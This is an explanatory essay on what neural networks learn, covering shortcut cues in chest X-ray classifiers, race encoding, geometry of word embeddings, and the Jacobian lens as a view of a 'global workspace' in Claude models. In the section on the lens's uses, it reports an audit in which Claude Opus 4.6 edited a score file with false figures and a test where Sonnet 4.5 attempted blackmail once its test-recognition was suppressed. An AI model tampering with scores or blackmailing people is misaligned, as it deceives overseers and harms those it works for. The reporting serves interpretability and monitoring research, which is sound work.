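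A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on X-rays from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone, and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The combined figure was higher because most X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

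The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from those two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone. To test whether a pneumonia network would use the hospital as a cue, the researchers assembled training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

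| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This evidence is strong because the researchers changed how useful the cue was, and the results changed with it. Developers trained the network to predict pneumonia, and its reliance on hospital cues emerged during training. They had nevertheless made those cues useful by pooling data from hospitals with very different rates of disease. Relying on the cues would have improved the network's score on an ordinary test using held-out X-rays from the same hospitals.

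Newer architectures have not solved the problem. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven architectures on each of four public collections and found that a classifier could still identify an X-ray's collection almost perfectly. One network fell from an AUC of 0.921 on the NIH collection to 0.516, close to guessing, on X-rays from Stanford. Results varied a lot, and a ResNet-50 trained on the same NIH data fell only from 0.914 to 0.882 on a Spanish collection. Some of the losses may also come from labels, since two radiologists who checked samples from two of the collections often disagreed with the official diagnosis.

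Networks can also use one disease as a shortcut for another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built *RoentMod*, an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. When they added one disease, current diagnostic models, including large general-purpose ones, also tended to raise their predictions for others. Some of those predictions may have been right, because the editor also tended to enlarge the heart. For most of the other diseases it added, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of images.

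Training on edited X-rays greatly reduced the unwanted effect and improved accuracy for most diseases, including at other hospitals. But the retrained network learned a milder shortcut in the opposite direction. It tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, probably because each edit had added only one disease.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even for images from hospitals not included in the training data.

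The researchers tested the obvious explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, a patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together with 0.65. The networks still did well when a filter removed so much of the image that radiologists couldn't tell it was an X-ray. No single region or level of detail accounted for the result.

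The researchers trained these networks to predict race by supplying it as a label. Networks trained only to find disease matter more to hospitals. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the work, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a probe to predict race from such a network's activations. It reached an AUC of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. The developers had not trained the disease network to encode race, so this information is emergent.

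A network trained to detect disease in X-rays may encode race even if that training didn't create the representation, because activations can preserve information that was already in the pixels. The right control is a network that has never learned from X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes earlier work that used this kind of control. Networks trained on a single disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on ImageNet photographs did, which suggests that the X-ray training had added little.

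Sutariya and Petersen's own disease network gave a much weaker signal, with an AUC of 0.639 at the original hospital and 0.623 at another. They had used only frontal X-rays, included one per patient, and balanced the test set by race and disease, but didn't test which of these choices made the difference. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC at the second hospital to 0.593 while barely affecting diagnosis. Cropping made no difference to the AUC at the original hospital, so it is at best a partial remedy.

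It is still unclear which features the networks use to predict race. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares X-rays of White and Asian patients, attributes the predictions largely to non-biological confounders, circumstances that happen to differ between the groups. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race from ultrasound videos of the heart less accurately than age or sex, apparently by relying on known confounders. Gichoya and colleagues had ruled out several simple confounders individually, but accepted that a combination might explain part of the effect.

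A network that encodes race need not use it in a diagnosis. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers for differences between race groups. Within each of two hospitals, none of the classifiers ranked patients with a disease above those without it significantly better in one race group than in another. But when the same cut-off score was used for everyone, false alarm rates differed significantly between race groups for 107 of the classifiers at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other hospital they differed significantly for 54, with a median gap of 6.

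The same pattern appeared when the classifiers used features from a network with random weights. Unequal errors therefore don't prove that a network has learned to represent race, and removing such a representation might not remove the errors. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off for each group before retraining. Using different cut-offs may or may not be legal, and a later section covers discrimination law.

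### Learning without labels

Some of those classifiers used features from DINO, a family of image models trained without any labels. This is called self-supervised training, because the task comes from the images themselves. DINO's training procedure makes several versions of a photograph by cropping it and changing its colours. A student network learns to give the same output for one version as a teacher network gives for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Developers choose which crops and colour changes the output should be stable under, but they don't name anything in the picture.

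When Bau and colleagues examined ten early self-supervised networks, they found many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The detectors varied clearly with the training task. A network that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour. A network that learned to match video frames with sounds had some detectors for people and cars, which often make noise.

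DINO's features are more varied. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 concepts learned from its activations, and examines which of these emergent concepts are useful for different tasks. Those useful for naming objects include "elsewhere" detectors, which respond to the parts of an image where the object is not. Boundary concepts help separate objects from their surroundings. Three groups of concepts correspond to cues for judging depth from a single image, though the training task doesn't involve measuring distance.

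DINO models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. Some versions also have register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch. Developers added these tokens but didn't specify what they would represent. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that the registers came to hold information about the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur.

The study also found signs that a list of separate directions does not fully describe what DINO represents. It proposes that the concepts form regions and that each patch's activations are a blend of a few typical examples, but it describes the evidence for this as preliminary.

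## What networks learn from text

A token is an entry in a vocabulary list, whereas a pixel's brightness measures something about the scene in front of the camera. Nothing in the entries for "March" and "April" marks them as neighbours, so a language model can learn that they belong together only from the way people use them. Some of the representations it learns closely follow simple word counts. Others hold the intermediate steps of a calculation and form because those steps help the model predict the next token.

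### Counting words that appear together

Two words co-occur when they appear near each other, for example within 16 words. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so researchers compare them with chance. Suppose that "ski" makes up one in 10,000 words of a text and "December" one in 2,000. If the two were unrelated, about one in 20 million pairs of nearby words would be "ski" with "December". If the real figure is four in 20 million, the pair's pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In general,

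PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ],

where P(i, j) is the share of nearby pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the words' shares of the text. The PMI is zero when a pair is exactly as common as chance would make it, and negative when the pair is rarer.

Word embedding programs such as word2vec (2013) give each word a vector and adjust the vectors until the dot product of any two is close to the words' pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the PMI table has 625 million entries. Vectors of 1,000 numbers each contain only 25 million numbers, so they can't reproduce the whole table. The closest approximation keeps the table's 1,000 strongest patterns and drops the rest. One pattern might give high scores to winter words and low scores to summer words. A word's score on a pattern, multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength,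 becomes one of the numbers in the word's vector.

A network learns word vectors from text much as a deep linear network learns the strongest patterns in a table of animals and plants, except that nobody writes the table. Developers choose the text, the size of the window and the length of the vectors, but the patterns emerge from the data.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the loop that months form in language models' representations to one property of ordinary text. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February co-occur about as often as November and December.

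An example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn have dot products that match all these values. For example, winter and spring have a dot product of 0, and winter and summer have one of −1. These vectors are evenly spaced points on a circle. Moving every season forward by one leaves the PMI values unchanged, just as a quarter turn of the circle leaves the dot products unchanged.

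With twelve months and a more realistic table, a single circle can't reproduce every entry, so the embeddings contain several. On the first circle, each month is 30° further round than the one before. On the second it is 60° further round, so the months go round twice in a year. The extra circles resemble the overtones of a musical note. If the tendency to co-occur fades exponentially as the interval grows, the radius of circle n is proportional to

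aₙ = √(2S / (1 + S²π²n²)),

where S measures how slowly the tendency fades. An S of 1 means that it falls to about 37% over half a year, before counting the route round the other side of the calendar. The first three radii are then about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. (The formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced words.) A plot of the two strongest coordinates therefore shows a circle, and a third coordinate bends it into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp.

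Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings built from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The months formed the predicted circle, although they had to leave out May when fitting the circle because "may" is also a verb. They found the same circle in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with May in its proper place, since the model could use the preceding words to distinguish the month from the verb. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the circles well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

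Years don't recur in a cycle as months do, so the theory predicts that their representations form an open curve with ripples, and they do. The curve from Wikipedia text has kinks at the two world wars, presumably because so many articles are about them. Gemma represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as unusually similar because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. For US states, the strongest pattern in Gemma separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and geographical patterns were weaker. Gemma's developers didn't intend either pattern, but both follow from their decision about how to split text into tokens.

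The circle of months is hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence count for every pair of months to the level expected by chance. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because their relationships to other words also reflect the seasons. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "hurricane" does the reverse. A table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but one that used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words was not. A developer who tried to keep a concept out of a network by deleting the obvious sentences about it might well fail for the same reason.

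The networks that learned clock arithmetic also placed their numbers on circles, but they did so because the circles made the additions in their task possible. The months form a circle even in word2vec, which never calculates with them. A language model can still use the circle once it exists, for example to work out which month comes five months after November.

### Chords and stars

Other kinds of regularity in the data should produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any set of changes that leaves the co-occurrence table the same. Its main example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One change shifts every chord by the same number of semitones, and another turns the pattern of notes upside down, which swaps major and minor chords. If neither change affects how often chords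 appear together, the embeddings must form two circles of the same size in the same plane, one for the major chords and one for the minor chords.

Bach's chords nearly meet this condition. When the researchers replaced entries that should be equal with their average, the simplified table accounted for 82% of the variation in the original. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that. The strongest plane in the embeddings was the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to arrange chords (C, G, D, A and so on). The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones.

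In the other example, Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion weights, represents 188 stars and constellations roughly as points on a sphere, in positions that match those in the sky. Storan and colleagues found a weaker version of this sphere in word counts from four stargazing guides. Its average similarity to the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the language model and 0.22 for shuffled names. This is weaker evidence than the chords, because they selected the four guides from 24 astronomy books partly because their word counts already reflected positions in the sky. Still, the result makes it plausible that the model's sphere also comes from text, since simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much of the same kind of writing would produce an equally sharp one.

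The mathematics in both papers applies to word embeddings, and only for families of words with a regular structure. Most words don't belong to such a family. Researchers have observed that larger models often show the same patterns, but the mathematics doesn't cover those models.

Word pairs also capture little of grammar. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) followed speech and text models through training and found that representations of speech sounds, words and syntax formed in successive stages. Children learn in broadly the same order, but the models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

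### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

A model could name the capital of the state containing Dallas from word statistics alone, because "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together. It could also work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to see which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link with Dallas would not easily explain that answer, because Dallas has little to do with Sacramento.

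*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that researchers changed the operation a model applied. When they replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before writing the second line, then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though it didn't rhyme.

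The training objective rewards only correct predictions of the next token, yet the model learns to represent Texas between the question and the answer, and a rhyme several words ahead. Both representations are emergent, and they come from the task more than from simple regularities in the data. The data contain the facts about Texas, but the model has to combine two of them to produce the right token. Similarly, the last word of a poet's line is easier to predict when the earlier words prepare for it.

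### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph takes a lot of preparation and covers only one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method that takes much less work, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and used it on Anthropic's Claude models. The J-lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

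The method starts from the effect of a small change. If someone slightly changes the residual stream at one token in a middle layer, the final layer changes too, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table that records how much each number at the end changes for each number in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

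lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The model uses its own table, W_U, to turn the last layer's residual stream into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A residual stream with only two numbers can illustrate this if we leave out the last two functions. Suppose the model scores "legs" by the first number and "spider" by the second, and the stream in a middle layer is (2, 0). An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly and scores "legs" 2 and "spider" 0. But suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers and halve them. The average Jacobian then turns (2, 0) into (0, 1), so "legs" scores 0 and "spider" scores 1. The J-lens corrects for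 how later layers rearrange information, which is why it works better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

The averaging matters because a change can make a word more likely on a single prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The average keeps only effects common to many contexts.

Anyone with an open model can try this. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the website Hugging Face, describes a test of a small Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens's top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws" in later layers. With the logit lens, "spider" didn't appear until after layer 26.

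### A small set of word-linked patterns

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more words than dimensions, so countless mixtures of these directions can produce any given activation. In practice, only a few directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight.

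The J-space component of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of its variation. It is also informative only in the network's middle layers. In roughly the first third of the layers the words are mostly noise, and in the last few they match the token the model is about to produce.

Twenty-five words in the J-space represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the J-space by the time the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. The J-space was evidently representing the category "animal" through the words that belong to it.

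Gurnee and colleagues' main test was to swap two directions. They measured how strongly an activation pointed along each of them, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation alone. Some of their results were striking:

| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer → Rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
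| Give the opposite of "small", in Chinese | big → long | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night" | fight → light | "the coming fight" | "the morning light" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

### Report, control and reasoning

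The first of these tests checks whether the model can report what it is representing. Swaps like the one between soccer and rugby put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is partly a result of the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. For a fairer test, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without using the J-lens and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

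To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could control what appeared in its J-space, researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-space, though never in the copied text. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a topic also made the topic appear in the J-space, though less often than telling the model to think about it.

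The models appear to use these directions for reasoning, although nothing in how the lens was built implies that they should. When researchers swapped the unstated middle step in 50 two-step questions, as in the spider example, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new step in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

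These results may have a simpler explanation. The direction for "France" might overlap with the one for "Paris", or both might contain a general Frenchness that the model combines with "capital city" to get the answer, without a separate intermediate step. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), finds this persuasive, and he reproduced the main results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But he found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some of Qwen's prompts, so the simpler explanation may hold in some cases.

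The representations are also partly reusable. The same swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked worst for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because its representation of them doesn't line up with the directions for number words.

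### What suppression breaks and spares

The last row of the table of swaps shows that the model doesn't always use the J-space. "Spanish" was present in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 continued the passage, but changing it didn't change the writing. The model also didn't rely on the J-space for line breaks. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was continuing such a text. When someone asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines.

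Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more generally. At every token, across a range of middle layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. The model still produced fluent text, but its performance on other tasks varied widely.

| Little or no effect | Large effect |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step reasoning |
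| Classifying sentiment | Open trivia questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translation |
| Finding the odd one out | Analogies and a simple letter cipher |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Summaries and sonnets |

With the strongest suppression, scores on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and scores on the other tasks on the right fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it then didn't have to hold the steps internally.

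Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks on the left as automatic and those on the right as flexible. That is a reasonable summary, but they acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. Multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions can test the same fact, for example, but only the trivia questions depended heavily on the J-space.

This limits how well the J-lens can explain a decision. It can reveal reasons that a model doesn't state. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false figures. In the blackmail test described earlier, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers removed these and similar directions, the model attempted blackmail in 13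 of 180 runs, compared with none before. It still refused in most runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. But a lending model that had turned down thousands of similar applicants might do so automatically, and the reason might then never appear in the J-space.

### Limits of the lens

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two words, and the person reading the lens's output has to notice that they belong together. The output also doesn't show how the words relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from a question about spiders or from a story about eight people running from one. At some points in the text the top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know why. They also don't know what causes a concept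 to enter the J-space, or whether the early layers contain something similar that the lens doesn't detect.

They advise against relying on the J-lens alone to catch a misbehaving model, because a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space. Nanda expects it to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false alarms.

Some of the J-space's apparent importance may also come from the way researchers look for it, because the method selects for directions with wide influence. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that it favours "coherent features", which are roughly directions along which a small change grows as it passes through the network and has consistent effects across the text. This is a reason not to treat the J-space as a separate component with sharp boundaries, though it doesn't explain why, in experiments, swapping the J-space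 part of an independently obtained vector worked far better than swapping the rest.

### The comparison with the brain

The experiments take their design from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as a set of specialised systems that work largely in isolation and share selected information through a small common channel. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a leading version of the theory, commented on drafts of the work and suggested further tests. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they see close parallels to the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its wide connections to the rest of the network and its role in flexible tasks.

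Gurnee and colleagues tested whether information enters the J-space all at once, as the theory requires, by blending the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none step, but they consider it unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble a person's.

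They also list large differences. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The brain probably has cells dedicated to its workspace, but J-lens directions share their neurons with everything else. A transformer can also retrieve information from any earlier token, so it has less need to keep that information active. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this makes Claude conscious, while Dehaene and Naccache find many of the ingredients but urge caution.

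### Why such a workspace would form

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the company did not design the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a base model, before any post-training. A later section covers how post-training affects it. Developers chose to give the network a residual stream but did not specify how the layers should use it.

Nanda suggests a reason training would produce a shared format. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", the text that follows could concern his sport or his city, so the model retrieves facts about both. Many later parts of the network may need the fact that he played basketball, and many other names lead to the same fact. If "basketball" always has the same direction, all of those parts can use it, whichever name led to it. On this account, the task makes a shared format useful, and the data determine which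 concepts are in it.

The close link with words may also come from the task. A language model always outputs tokens, so a format already close to the vocabulary needs little translation. Gurnee and colleagues draw a testable prediction from this. If the kind of output shapes the workspace, a language model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace.

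## Whether different networks arrive at the same representations

The J-space appeared in Anthropic's Claude models and in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. If networks from different developers consistently form the same representations, the data and the task probably determine them more than the developers do. But if the representations vary with the training recipe, a developer who chooses the recipe also influences which representations form, and may do so unknowingly.

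### Comparing two networks

Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because the layers may differ in width and training can put the same information in different neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared how each network arranges the same set of inputs. They made a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and then measured how well the two tables match. The simplest version of their measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, is

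CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each neuron's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each input, researchers list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network and count how many appear on both lists:

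score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k).

Suppose an image network processes five pictures, a language model processes their captions, and each has a single neuron:

| | Samoyed | Wolf | Cat | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

With k = 1, the Samoyed's nearest neighbour is the wolf in the image network and the cat in the language model. The nearest neighbours of the wolf and the cat also differ between the networks, and only those of the car and the bus match, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours are the other two animals in both networks, and for the car and the bus one of the two neighbours matches, so the score rises to 0.8. CKA, which for single neurons is the square of the ordinary correlation, is 0.90. Both networks separate animals from vehicles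 but arrange the animals differently, which substantially lowers only the k = 1 score.

### The Platonic hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows.

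Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues also compared image networks with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they measured what share of the 10 nearest neighbours the two networks had in common. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores. Only CLIP had been trained to match pictures with text, so in the other networks the similarity arose without such training. The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

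"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) suggests three reasons why different networks might arrive at the same representations. A network that must do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because each task rules some out. Larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which would keep large networks from using their spare capacity on unusual ones.

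Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Pictures then co-occur as often as their matching sentences do, so a network whose dot products match the pointwise mutual information, as in word embeddings, learns the same similarities from either source. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as their example "I believe in the freedom of speech", are hard to depict. They expect representations to converge only as far as the inputs carry the same information.

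### Shuffling the captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider networks can score higher because even two unrelated sets of random activations have a CKA above zero, and it grows with the number of neurons per test input. In the Wikipedia comparison, the widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were pictures. Deeper networks can score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so two networks with 30 layers each have 900 chances of a lucky match.

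The remedy is a shuffle test. Researchers pair each picture with a random caption, repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, and do this a few hundred times. They then find the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below c. If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20.

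For mutual nearest neighbours at a single pair of layers, the average shuffled score is k/(n − 1). This is the chance that a neighbour from the first network is also one of the k neighbours in the second, out of n − 1 other inputs, and it doesn't depend on the networks' width. In the five-picture example it is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2, which makes the scores of 0.4 and 0.8 less impressive. With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, it is about 0.01.

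Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of image and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as refining the Platonic one.

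### What exactly converges

Looking for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures is still a coarse test, because a picture's closest match in such a small collection may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million pictures and captions instead. With k = 10, the score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When k was set to 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the score for pictures and captions stayed stable. The two networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently, like the animals in the five-picture example. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and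 reasoning.

Poor captions may explain part of that. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models using careful descriptions written by people. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its similarity to an image network was 0.66 with these descriptions, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The best similarity scores between image and language models exceeded 0.3, higher than the score between CLIP's own image and text parts. Networks of the same type scored about 0.5 with each other. These comparisons again used only 1,024 pictures, so they don't address the disagreement over fine detail.

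*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between networks extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers compared spanning trees, which join all the inputs using the smallest total length of links, like the shortest road network that reaches every town. Larger models shared more links. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared neighbour when the two networks put it at different distances. A lenient rule kept 85.6% of the neighbour score, and a much stricter one kept 5.8%. Much of that drop comes from the stricter rule itself, which removes almost two thirds of the credit for a 1% difference in distance. More tellingly, the score's increase with model size also flattened.

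These results conflict less than they seem to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the tests in a lattice, a partial ordering by strength. Two networks with the same distances must also rank those distances in the same order, and two with the same ranking must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse isn't true, so a pair can easily pass a neighbour test and fail a distance test. Huh and colleagues made a claim about distances but supported it mainly with evidence about neighbours. The spanning tree also adds less evidence than it appears to, because about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

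Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend disappears after calibration. The shuffled threshold comes from the layers most prone to chance similarity, even if the best real match is between other layers. For three sizes of the LLaMA-1 language model, calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed layers, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four model families they tested. But the neighbour trend can be fragile too. In one family, it went from 0.84 to −0.92 at a middle layer when they stopped clipping extreme activations before the comparison. Coarse agreement about neighbours is well supported, but whether whole arrangements converge is still an open question.

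### What a shared structure is about

Even a perfect match between two networks would not show what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active for dogs and sometimes for a horse in bad light. It might mean "dog" and occasionally be wrong, or it might mean "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. Correlations are consistent with both interpretations, and finding the same state in a second network rules out neither.

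For example, two pneumonia networks like those described earlier, trained on X-rays from the same hospitals, could group patients the same way because both detect disease or because both detect which hospital took the X-ray.

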